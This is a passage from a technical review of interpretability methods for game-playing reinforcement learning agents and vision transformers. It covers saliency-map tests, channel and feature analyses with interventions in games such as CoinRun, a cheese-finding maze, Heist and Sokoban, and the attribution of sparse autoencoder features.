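The formula suggests a reason. If blurring changes the last hidden layer by Δh, the outputs change by WΔh, where W is the output layer's weights. For random weights with variance σ² and m actions, the average squared change is

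mσ² × |Δh|²

The map then mostly shows how much the blur changes the last hidden layer's activations, whichever random weights the output layer has. If the trained weights also pass on most of that change, the maps made with trained and random weights will look alike.

Next came an insertion test, in which Huber and colleagues uncovered 84 pixels at a time. They recorded the Q-value of the agent's action and also its advantage, which is that Q-value minus the average over all actions. The Q-value mostly reflects how good the situation is, and the advantage reflects why this action is better than the others. These are the results for Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better:

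| Output and fill in the test | Occlusion | Greydanus | SARFA | RISE | LIME (three versions) | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 to 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Q-value, random pixels | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.46 to 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, random pixels | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.44 to −0.36 | −0.22 |

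With a black fill, occlusion was best at finding what affects the Q-value, and SARFA was best at finding what affects the choice of action. For example, SARFA's maps for Ms. Pac-Man never highlighted the displayed score, while those of the other methods often did. The score helps to estimate future reward, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction.

Both methods used black patches to make their maps, and both did worse than a random map when the fill was random pixels. When Huber and colleagues made the occlusion maps with grey patches instead, the Q-value result for random pixels rose from 0.54 to 2.98, and the results for black fell to about the level of a random map. The fill mattered more than the method in this case. LIME did best on most measures in Breakout, which was an exception to the general pattern.

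### What the maps can still support

In Pong, a correct importance map can lead to a wrong explanation of how an agent plays. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained an agent whose importance maps looked sensible. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), such maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent tracks everything relevant. But when Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, the agent could no longer catch the ball.

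The opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball, so the agent had learned to estimate the ball's height from the paddle. The map correctly highlighted the paddle, but it couldn't show what the agent used it for. Blüml and colleagues argue that only changing the game can reveal such shortcuts. They tested several kinds of agent on about 30 variants, most of them simplified, of 17 Atari games, and performance dropped for every kind of agent.

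Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) accept this criticism and add the missing experiments in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the best recent defence of saliency maps. They sum the saliency of the pixels in each object, average over many screens and compare agents trained with different algorithms. An object's size or colour can distort a single map, but both are the same for every agent compared. Their main maps come from a method that passes the output backwards through the layers, but they repeated the key results with gradients and with Greydanus and colleagues' approach.

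In Breakout, the bricks received about 60 percent of the total saliency in agents trained with DQN or a variant of it, and about 20 percent in agents trained with A2C or PPO. This suggests that changing the bricks should hurt the DQN agents more. When Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour, the DQN agents lost nearly all their reward during parts of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

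The researchers also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. The maps still showed some saliency for this ball, and when the agents could reach only one ball, they sometimes chose the unrewarded one. In a version that rewarded hitting the second ball, both the saliency and the agents' choices shifted towards it. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change the agents' preferences.

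These results support using maps to compare agents and to decide what to change in the game. They don't show that a map of a single frame explains the action in that frame. The Breakout evidence also comes from only two groups of algorithms, which differ in many ways besides their saliency.

Other work from 2026 likewise gives more weight to interventions. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) scores an explanation by whether a language model can use it to predict the agent's decision in a new situation. It treats the results of editing the game state as faithful evidence because they show the agent's actual decisions, and it treats SHAP scores as useful but potentially noisy. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console as a program that supports gradients and reproduces 64 games exactly. Researchers can use it to check an explanation of how the joystick affects the screen against the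 console's known workings, but they have no such reference for the agent's own network.

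## What do the units inside game-playing agents respond to?

Heat maps of an agent's policy or value function show which pixels affect its decisions, but not through which hidden units. To study those units, researchers have mostly used patches of the screen or changes to the game itself. Changing the game, as Atrey and colleagues did to test saliency maps, produces ordinary frames instead of visibly edited ones.

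### A unit that follows the submarine

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) collects agents trained on 55 Atari games with seven algorithms. Its software includes a patch tool that takes the frames that activate a unit most and crops each one to the receptive field of the peak activation. The tool also records where each peak lies in the activation map.

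The agents' networks have three convolutional layers, with filters 8, 4 and 3 positions wide and strides of 4, 2 and 1. A position in the third layer therefore has a receptive field 1 + 7 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels wide. The screen is scaled to 84 × 84 pixels, so each 36 × 36 patch covers about 18 percent of its area.

The best-known unit from this work belongs to an agent that plays Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and has to surface for oxygen. Such and colleagues noticed it in a video that showed all the network's activations beside the game, where the brightest unit in the third layer moved with the submarine. They checked this with the patch tool, and the top patches contained the submarine.

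The video is better evidence than the patches because it shows the activation following the submarine around the screen. The patches show only the unit's strongest responses, and a region that covers 18 percent of the screen usually contains other things too. Neither method shows whether the unit also responds to other objects of similar shape. Erasing the submarine from some frames and adding it to others would have tested the link more directly.

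Such and colleagues found no submarine unit in agents trained with two evolutionary algorithms, which improve a network by trying random changes to its weights. Activations in those agents seemed to be spread over more units. The agents also played differently, which may help explain the result. They dived to the bottom and shot fish until the oxygen ran out, so they may have had less need to track the submarine's position.

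The patch tool also found two first-layer units whose patches would be easy to misread. One always had its highest activation at the same place on the screen, so it may help later layers locate other things. Seeing this requires the recorded positions, because the patches alone would suggest that the unit responds to a piece of scenery. The other unit responded to blinking objects, including the oxygen meter when it runs low. A filter can detect blinking by comparing the four most recent frames, which the network receives together, but a patch cut from a single frame can't show it.

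### Coins, buzzsaws and a speed marker

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels, in which the agent avoids buzzsaws and enemies and collects a coin at the end of each level. In 2020, researchers published a detailed study of an agent trained on it. The agent sees one 64 by 64 pixel colour image at a time and has no memory, so the game shows its horizontal and vertical speed as shades of grey in two small squares in the top left corner. The coin is the only reward, so the value function is roughly the agent's estimated probability of finishing the level.

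The researchers first tried to optimise images for each unit. Beyond the first layer, this produced only featureless clouds of colour, so they turned to patches from real frames. They concentrated on the third of the five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels, because they found few interpretable features in the others. They reduced the channels to a shorter list of features using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations at each position as a sum of a few recurring combinations of channels, with no negative amounts. Most of these combinations consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the features are close to single units.

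For each feature, the researchers displayed patches from the positions where it activated most strongly, then named it by hand. Some names were simple, such as "coin" or "left edge of box". Others listed alternatives, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

The patches that activate a feature most strongly may not show everything it responds to, especially in a game where some things stay in the same part of the frame. In CoinRun, the agent is always in the centre and the speed marker is always in the corner. One channel can respond to the marker there and to something unrelated elsewhere, because the network's fully connected layers have separate weights for each position and can treat the two responses differently.

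To look for such cases, the researchers found the frame with the strongest activation at each position, then arranged the patches in a grid that matched the frame. For the coin feature, the left half of the grid was nearly blank because coins never appear on that side. But the top left corner showed a strong response to the speed marker when it was white (meaning the agent is moving right at full speed), so "coin detector" is an incomplete name for this feature.

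### From features to the value function

The next step was to measure how each feature affects the agent's estimate of success. The researchers used Integrated Gradients, but started from the hidden layer's activations instead of the pixels. Let aᵢ be one activation, a the whole layer, and F the calculation that turns the layer into a value. The attribution is

Gᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ at αa) dα

The integral is the average gradient as α scales the whole layer up from zero to its actual activations. The attributions for all the activations add up to F(a) − F(0).

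Averaging the gradient matters when an effect levels off. Suppose the value is 0.5 when the coin feature is inactive, rises by 0.04 for each increase of 1 in the feature's activation, and stops rising at an activation of 10. At an activation of 12, the gradient is zero, so the coin would seem irrelevant if we used that gradient alone. Between 0 and 12, the gradient is 0.04 for ten-twelfths of the range and zero for the rest, so its average is about 0.033. Multiplying the average by 12 gives 0.4, which is exactly how much the coin feature has raised the value.

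NMF worked even better on these attributions than on the activations. Attributions give little weight to a channel that responds strongly to something that hardly affects the value. Coins usually had positive attribution and enemies negative.

The exceptions show why a single attribution is hard to interpret. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right next to it. The researchers' best guess is that this happens because some things tend to appear together. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If seeing the end should raise the value by 2 percentage points, the network can add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the right total in training, but the second gives the wall a negative attribution. Later experiments showed that CoinRun agents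 are better described as trying to reach the end of the level than as trying to get the coin, which readers would not have guessed from the positive attribution for coins.

The researchers searched for moments when events turned out much better or worse than the value function had predicted. In one case, the value jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to lie next to a wall and resembled a coin. In another, the value fell from 94 to 85 percent because the agent's own grey-blue figure, crouching against a mottled background, resembled a buzzsaw. These errors are accidental sufficiency tests, showing that the right colours and shapes are enough to affect the value without a real coin or buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to change what the agent did.

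### Removing the buzzsaw feature

To check their interpretation, the researchers edited the network's weights so that the next layer could no longer read a chosen feature. If v is the feature's direction among the channels, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ / |v|²

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The result is the same as subtracting the part of the activations that lies along v. If v is (0.8, 0.6) and two channels have activations of 10 and 5, that part is 0.8 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 11. Subtracting 11 × (0.8, 0.6) leaves 1.2 and −1.6, which contain nothing of the feature. Since most of the features were nearly single channels, the edit amounted to disconnecting one channel.

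They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and counted the failures by what the agent hit:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

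Removing the buzzsaw feature made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and had almost no effect on the other failures. This is much stronger evidence than a gallery of patches, because the researchers chose the edit based on the feature's name and it caused the kind of failure they predicted. The edit for left-moving enemies also increased collisions with right-moving ones, probably because enemies can turn round.

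The last row shows that the edit removed only part of the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws. Making buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by 31.83 percentage points, while removing the feature raised it by 12.39, or 39 percent as much. Repeating the edit increased that share to at most about 50 percent before the agent's other abilities suffered, so the network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws.

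One of the researchers later warned about the separate feature they had named "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". All its top examples contained buzzsaws, but during play it was often active on platforms without any. This can happen even when a buzzsaw adds little to the activation. If a platform raises the activation by 10 and a buzzsaw raises it by another 2, every platform produces a strong response, but the highest activations, at 12, all come from platforms with a buzzsaw. Someone who sees only those examples would probably name the feature after the buzzsaw.

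Features seem more likely to have recognisable themes when an agent's training is more varied. The researchers trained other agents on between 100 and 100,000 fixed levels, and two of them judged which features made sense. On average, they accepted 20 percent of the features in agents trained on 100 levels and 84 percent in those trained on 100,000. The agents trained on fewer levels also did much worse on new levels. The judgements were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5 percent of the features and the other accepted 8.75 percent.

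### Channels that follow the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent, drawn as a mouse, that other researchers had trained to find cheese in random mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 squares in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

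In a blog post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) describe how they found the relevant units. They built a maze editor that redrew the network's activation maps whenever they changed the maze. They then looked through the 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, of a layer about halfway through the network. In channel 55, the activation was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere, and the positive spot moved when they moved the cheese. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly but consistently less likely to go for the cheese. Ten other channels also tracked the cheese's location.

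Mini and colleagues next tested whether these 11 channels carry anything besides the cheese's location by replacing the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location, the mouse's behaviour shouldn't change when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should act as if it were there. They ran this test at the square where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the mouse's most probable action changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11 percent when they matched.

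A broader version of the test gave less clear results. It averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes and also covered 11 other channels chosen at random.

| Replaced channels | Same cheese location | Random cheese location |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's location makes a difference only for the channels that track it. But if those channels carried no other information, the figure for matching locations should be close to zero, whereas it is higher than the figure for the random channels. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts. They suggest that they may have selected channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour, and that averaging over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones. The results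 are consistent with the channels mainly encoding the cheese's location but also responding to other parts of the maze.

### Moving the mouse with one number

If later layers use channel 55 to locate the cheese, an artificial activation in it should attract the mouse. Mini and colleagues set a single position in the channel to +5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for targets near the mouse's usual route to the top right corner.

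To measure the effect, they calculated the probability that the mouse takes the direct path to a target and adjusted it for the path's length:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

The terms p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities of the correct action at the t steps. For three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and P is 0.71. In mazes 13 squares wide, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures are not success rates. If the probability were 0.647 at every step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only 1.3 percent of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour.

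Placing real cheese at the target attracted the mouse more reliably than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has mechanisms for seeking cheese beyond the 11 channels. The CoinRun edit led to a similar conclusion about buzzsaws. In both agents, the edits confirm that certain channels contribute to the behaviour but show that they aren't its only cause.

Channels that respond to the same thing can also have different effects. The activation maps of channels 42, 55 and 88 all follow the cheese. Editing channel 88 moved the mouse in much the same way as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affected it only in certain parts of the maze. One could not have predicted this difference from the maps.

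Turner and colleagues call channel 55 part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of the post asked why they don't call it the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. The edits fit either description, because the mouse would go to the same square whether they gave it a false belief about the cheese's location or a new goal.

### A channel for "go up"

Another researcher later examined the last convolutional layer of the same network, using two mazes that differ by a single wall. The path from the mouse to the cheese leads up in one maze and right in the other. Channel 121 had one of the largest differences in activation between the two. The researcher rotated the pair to get eight mazes and added up the channel's activations in each. The total was above 35 in the two mazes where the path led up, and 10.4 or less in the other six.

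"The path to the cheese leads up" would be a natural name for this channel, but it holds only while the cheese is near the top right corner, as it was in training. The clearest figures are for channel 73, which behaves the same way for "right". The researcher looked at squares where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate and where channel 73 was highly active:

| Cheese location | Mouse goes right | Right leads to the cheese | Right leads to the corner |
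|---|---|---|---|
| Near the top right corner | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| Elsewhere | 98% | 33% | 67% |

The mouse almost always goes right when the channel is highly active, whether or not the cheese is in that direction. "Go right" is therefore a better name for the channel than one that mentions cheese. Only mazes unlike those in training could show this, because both names fit equally well in the training mazes.

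To test the idea on channel 121, the researcher predicted that removing its signal to go up would help when the cheese was in the bottom right corner, where that signal should usually be harmful. In 1,000 such mazes, the mouse found the cheese 40 percent of the time normally and 52 percent of the time with channel 121 set to zero.

Comparing two nearly identical mazes revealed the channel's role, because the wall that differed between them changed the correct move and almost nothing else. A patch cut from the screen would not have revealed this role, since the channel's activation depends on the route through the maze.

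### One set of channels for several objects

In Heist, another maze game, the agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), opens the matching locks and reaches a gem. In work published in 2026, a researcher trained a small network, based on the CoinRun agent's design, to play Heist. The maze agent had a set of channels for cheese, so this agent might have separate channels for each key and for the gem.

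The researcher placed the agent in a T-shaped maze and replayed the same actions four times, changing only the object at the end of the corridor. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels. For example, a channel's average activation over three frames might be −6, −5 and −3 with a blue key and −4, −3 and −1 with a gem, which is the same pattern shifted up by 2. The actual patterns for different objects had average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in the two layers tested.

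The researcher followed these averages through whole games and found that they rose sharply each time the agent collected something. In the activation maps, strongly negative regions covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and each region rose to nearly zero once the agent had collected the object there. In one game, the average for one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8. So a channel's level mainly reflects how much the agent still has to do, and where. Recording activations only after the network has set negative values to zero would hide this pattern. In the maze agent, by contrast, Turner and colleagues think that the negative values in channel 55 have little effect on behaviour.

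In the most convincing check, the researcher set the activations in chosen regions to zero, as if the agent had already finished there. The test maze had four arms with a different object in each, and no locks to block the agent's way. When the researcher zeroed three regions, the agent went to the remaining one every time. This also worked after the researcher swapped the objects around, so the negative values mark places rather than particular objects. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough.

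A cruder intervention also changed the agent's target. Normally, the agent went to the blue key first in 93 percent of trials. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key in 94 percent, perhaps because the higher activations resemble those from later in a game, when the blue key is gone. Subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key in 52 percent, which that resemblance wouldn't explain. These shifts are off-distribution, so the agent may change its target for reasons that don't affect it in normal games. The region test is better evidence because zero is within the normal range of activations.

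The results come from one small network playing one game, mostly at a single point in its training. The negative regions also appeared at other points, but the roles of individual channels changed.

### Dedicated and shared channels

The agents for Seaquest, CoinRun and the cheese maze have channels that respond mainly to one kind of object, while the Heist agent's later layers reuse the same channels for several. An obvious explanation is that the agents have different numbers of goals. An agent that only looks for cheese can devote channels to it, but one that needs four objects in turn may do better with channels that respond to any place it still has to go.

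CoinRun complicates this explanation. Its agent also deals with several kinds of object, and its network is very similar to the Heist agent's, yet many of its features separate coins, buzzsaws and enemies. The behaviour each object requires may matter more than the number of kinds, since the CoinRun agent has to approach coins and avoid buzzsaws, while the Heist agent has to approach every kind of object.

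Some of the contrast could also come from differences in the layers studied and the measurements used. The CoinRun features come from the third convolutional layer, and in later layers the researchers found mixtures of objects that they couldn't decipher. The Heist agent does have specialised channels in its first layer, including five that each identify the blue key with more than 90 percent accuracy. The CoinRun patches show where a feature is most active, while the main Heist comparison averages each channel over the whole screen, which can hide a strong response at a few positions. Comparing the two agents at matching layers with the same measurement would help separate these explanations.

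The evidence is also stronger for three of the four agents. For those three, researchers predicted how an edit would change the agent's behaviour and then observed that change. Nobody intervened on the fourth agent's submarine unit, so its role in the agent's play is unknown.

### Moves the agent has yet to make

In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless move can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined all 96 channels in the memory of a Sokoban agent. Only eight mainly represent visible things such as targets and boxes. Another 59, which they call path channels, represent future moves. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will later push a box to the right from that square. They could not find a pattern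 in 21 channels.

To check the labels, they tried to predict each channel's activation from known facts about the game. For every channel, predictions based only on visible objects had correlations below 0.2 with the actual activations. When they added the agent's future moves, the correlation rose to 0.66 for the channels that represent box movements. Covering a box or a target in an occlusion test would probably change such a channel's activation, since the plan depends on them. But the test would not reveal that the channel represents a push the agent will make several moves later.

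Taufeeque and colleagues then erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still lowered it by 41.3 percent. They also edited the box and agent movement channels to make the agent take a different action of their choice, which worked 88 percent of the time.

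### Labels made of logical conditions

People chose most of the unit names in these studies by looking at activations. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) automates the naming for agents that play Blackjack and LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently. These agents receive numbers such as height and speed instead of images. The method divides each number's range where the agent's value estimate changes most, which gives simple conditions such as "descending fast". It then combines conditions with "and", "or" and "not" to find the combination that best matches the states in which a unit is active. It scores each match with IoU, the overlap measure that Network Dissection uses for image regions.

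One LunarLander unit matched "left leg and right leg both touch the ground" with a score of 0.984. Another scored 0.999, but its formula joins five conditions and covers high altitude, fast sideways motion and several other situations. A high score means less for such a broad formula, because a condition that is always true would score 0.95 for a unit that is active in 95 percent of states.

Jiang and colleagues checked some of the labels by changing the game state. One unit responded when the spacecraft was to the right of the landing pad. Moving the spacecraft to the left changed the unit's activation from 4.00 to −4.48, and the agent switched from its left engine to its main engine. The change in activation supports the label, but the change of engine is weaker evidence about the unit's role because moving the spacecraft also alters the input to every other unit. Switching off only this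 unit while keeping the spacecraft on the right would show whether the agent's choice of engine depends on that unit.

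## Do these methods work on vision transformers and sparse autoencoder features?

Most of the tests so far used convolutional networks, in which each position of an activation map depends on a limited region of the image. Many newer image models are vision transformers, in which each position can depend on any part of the image. Occlusion still works on them, since it only requires altering an image and recording an activation. But we can no longer assume that the image content at the brightest part of an activation map caused the activation.

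### Patch tokens and attention

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and multiplies each patch's pixel values by a weight matrix to get one vector per patch, called a patch token. A 224 × 224 pixel image with 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The network also gives each token information about its position. Most designs add a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and collects information about the whole image.

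Tokens exchange information through attention. In every layer, each token assigns a weight to every token based on how well their vectors match. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the token receives the weighted average of the values the tokens supply. Suppose the token for a patch of lawn gives weights of 0.5 to a dog patch, 0.3 to another grass patch and 0.2 to a sky patch, and their values are 10, 2 and 0. It receives 5 + 0.6 + 0 = 5.6, mostly from the dog patch. So after a single layer, a token whose own pixels show only grass can carry information about a dog.

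In a vision transformer with global self-attention, every token's theoretical receptive field is the whole image from the first layer on. Researchers can still map a feature's activations by patch, but the map shows where the network holds the information, which may not be where the information came from.

### Bright patches that aren't the cause

Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 SAE features in each layer of CLIP by hand, looking for those whose brightest patches didn't match the source of the activation. Such features were scarce before layer 9, and the early ones all belonged to the class token. By layer 22, they made up about 14 percent. This estimate is rough because it relies on subjective judgements of only 100 features per layer, but it suggests that the brightest patch is still a fair first guess for most features.

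Judging a feature by its activation map gives systematically wrong answers for some features. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2, a transformer that learned from unlabelled images. They found that classification relies on "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere except on a particular object. A map of such a feature for rabbits would highlight the lawn but not the rabbit, and someone who trusted the map would call it a grass feature. Covering the rabbit would show whether the feature responds to grass or depends on the rabbit. If it depends on the rabbit, its activation on the lawn should change, although the lawn's pixels stay the same.

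Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether activations stay with the same image content. They enlarged a photograph until it was one patch wider and taller than the network's input, then took one input-sized crop from the top left and one from the bottom right. With a 16 × 16 grid, the two crops share 15 × 15 patches with identical pixels. A convolutional channel whose positions lie one patch apart would produce nearly the same map for both crops, shifted by one cell. In a transformer, each shared patch has a different position and slightly different surroundings in the two crops, and both differences can affect its token.

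To compare two maps, Ro and colleagues calculated how far, on average, activation has to move across the grid to turn one into the other. They began with outlier tokens, a few patch tokens with unusually large vectors that earlier research had linked to information about the whole image. They measured how the class token spreads its attention over these and over the other tokens. In the CLIP model ViT-L/14, attention to outlier tokens moved by 4.4 patches on average, compared with 1.3 for the rest. A one-patch shift was enough to change which patches the network used as outlier tokens.

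They then scored every SAE feature in the same way, using the five images that activated it most and dividing the distance by the grid's diagonal:

score = average distance moved / (15 × √2)

They set the boundary between stable and unstable features at 0.20 for this model, equivalent to a move of about 4.2 patches. Of the model's 32,768 features, 4,881 (15 percent) were above that boundary. In two other CLIP models, which had different boundaries, the shares were 29 and 32 percent.

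A high score is a good reason to distrust a feature's map, but a low score is weaker evidence that the map is reliable, because a feature could activate on the same patch of floor in both crops and still depend on something on the other side of the room.

Ro and colleagues also subtracted each group of features from the patch tokens and trained new linear classifiers on the remainder. In the smallest model, ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.8 to 64.9 percent without the stable features and rose to 75.5 percent without the unstable ones. But in a model with higher-resolution input, removing the stable features raised accuracy from 80.7 to 82.9 percent. The stable groups were two to six times as large as the unstable ones, so part of any loss in accuracy may come from removing more features. Removing the stable features made all three models worse at labelling individual patches by content, which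 fits better with the idea that these features carry local detail.

### Covering pixels or deleting tokens

In a vision transformer, a researcher can occlude a patch by deleting its token before the first layer, which isn't possible in an ordinary convolutional network. The remaining tokens keep their position information. Since the patch is removed rather than painted over, there is no grey square whose colour or edges could activate a feature.

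Deleting a token also changes the attention weights on the remaining tokens, because the weights must still add up to 1. The lawn token from the earlier example shows how this differs from replacing a patch with grey. Suppose a grey patch replaces the dog, receives the same attention and supplies 4.

| | From the dog's patch | From the grass | From the sky | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
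| Original image | 0.5 × 10 | 0.3 × 2 | 0.2 × 0 | 5.6 |
| Dog covered with grey | 0.5 × 4 | 0.3 × 2 | 0.2 × 0 | 2.6 |
| Dog's token deleted | none | 0.6 × 2 | 0.4 × 0 | 1.2 |

The dog contributed 5 of the original 5.6. Covering it lowers the total by only 3, because the grey patch also contributes. Deleting it lowers the total by 4.4, because the grass now gets twice the weight. Each method partly distorts the result in a different way, so a drop that appears under both is more convincing than one that appears under only one.

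Tokens must be deleted before the first layer. By layer 10, other tokens may already hold information about a dog in the image, so deleting the dog's token there would make the dog look less important than it is. Deleting an outlier token in a late layer could make a patch of blank wall look important, because the network had stored information about the whole image in that token.

An occluder can have any shape, whereas deleting tokens removes only whole patches. But it is hard to interpret the effect of an occluder that isn't aligned with the patch grid. With 16-pixel patches, a 16-pixel square placed 8 pixels off the grid in both directions covers a quarter of each of four patches, so it alters four tokens without removing any. Images with missing tokens can also be as unlike the training data as images with grey squares, unless the network was trained on images with patches left out.

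### Tracing an activation back to its source

Researchers usually interpret an SAE feature much as they interpret a convolutional channel. *NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical method. It discards features that are active on too few images, collects the images that activate each remaining feature most, cuts out the patches where the feature is most active, and uses another model to summarise what these patches have in common. If the content that activates the feature lies outside those patches, the summary describes the wrong content.

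Occlusion can correct this if the occluder is aligned with the patch grid. Measuring only the position that was originally most active can exaggerate the drop in activation, as it can in a convolutional channel. The risk is greater in a transformer because the peak can move to a distant token.

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, use attribution instead, which needs one forward and one backward pass. Their instance-specific effective receptive field maps how much each part of one image contributes to one activation. Zhou and colleagues measured a unit's receptive field by averaging aligned maps over many images. Averaging makes little sense for a transformer feature whose source may be to the left of the patch where the feature is active in one photograph and above it in the next.

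For convolutional networks, Kim and colleagues build the map layer by layer. The vector v at one position is a sum of contributions cᵢ from positions in the layer below, and each receives the share

μᵢ = (cᵢ · v) / |v|²

If v is (3, 4) and two positions contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4), their shares are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64. Each position's map is the average of the maps below it, weighted by these shares, and this repeats down to the pixels. For transformers, the maps are computed with AttnLRP, an existing method that starts from the SAE feature and divides its activation among the inputs of each step, including the tokens attended to.

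Some of the resulting maps completely change what a feature appears to represent. One feature in layer 22 of CLIP activated most strongly at tokens in seemingly arbitrary places. The attribution maps marked three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so Kim and colleagues named the feature "Three". For a feature named "Despair", the strongest activation was at a token on an empty stretch of floor, but the attribution map marked spilled pills.

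The paper's detailed figures are for class maps in convolutional networks. With a ResNet-50 on 752 images, the highest point of the full-resolution map fell on the object 95.3 percent of the time, compared with 94.6 percent for Grad-CAM. On a measure of faithfulness, a coarser version of the map scored 0.142 and the best competitor 0.135. The sharper, full-resolution map was less faithful, scoring 0.082.

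For SAE features, the evidence comes from an insertion test like the one Han and colleagues ran in 2025. Attribution again generally beat ranking the patches by brightness, with AttnLRP doing best and Integrated Gradients close behind. This shows that the marked patches help activate the feature on a blank background, but it doesn't confirm that the feature's name is right. Kim and colleagues called their method "Causal Feature Explanation" in 2025 and renamed it "Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation" in 2026, and they no longer claim to identify causes formally.

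Occlusion could test the claims further. If "Three" is the right name, covering one of the three round objects should lower the activation, and so should adding a fourth. The 2025 paper also reports that "Despair" activates only when a frowning face appears together with the pills. The interaction test for pairs of parts, such as the eye and the snout, would check this.

### Two features in the same patches

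Even a perfect map of which image patches cause a feature to activate may not show what the feature represents. For example, one feature may represent the colour of a bird's spotted neck and another its texture. Both would be active on the same patches of the same photographs, and covering the neck would deactivate both.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, approach the problem from the other side. Their method, RecSAEI, changes one feature inside the network and turns the altered tokens back into an image. If z is the feature's activation at a patch and w is the direction that the SAE adds to the token for that feature, the edited token is

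h′ = h + (γ − 1) × z × w

With z = 5 and γ = 0, the edit subtracts 5w and removes the feature. With γ = 2, it adds 5w and doubles the feature. The rest of the token does not change, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. RecSAEI edits only the patches that account for 80 percent of the feature's activation, then passes the tokens to a separate image decoder. The top images for one feature suggested that it could represent pale tail feathers, birds in flight or prominent tails. Increasing the feature turned the tail white in the decoded images, which suggests that it represents the tail's colour.

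To find out whether such images help, Gu and colleagues tested 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and network. For each feature, they chose five pairs of photographs that were similar overall but differed strongly in that feature's activation. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, had to pick the photograph with the higher activation. These are its accuracies for features of the transformer DINOv3, where guessing would give 50 percent:

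| Evidence shown | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
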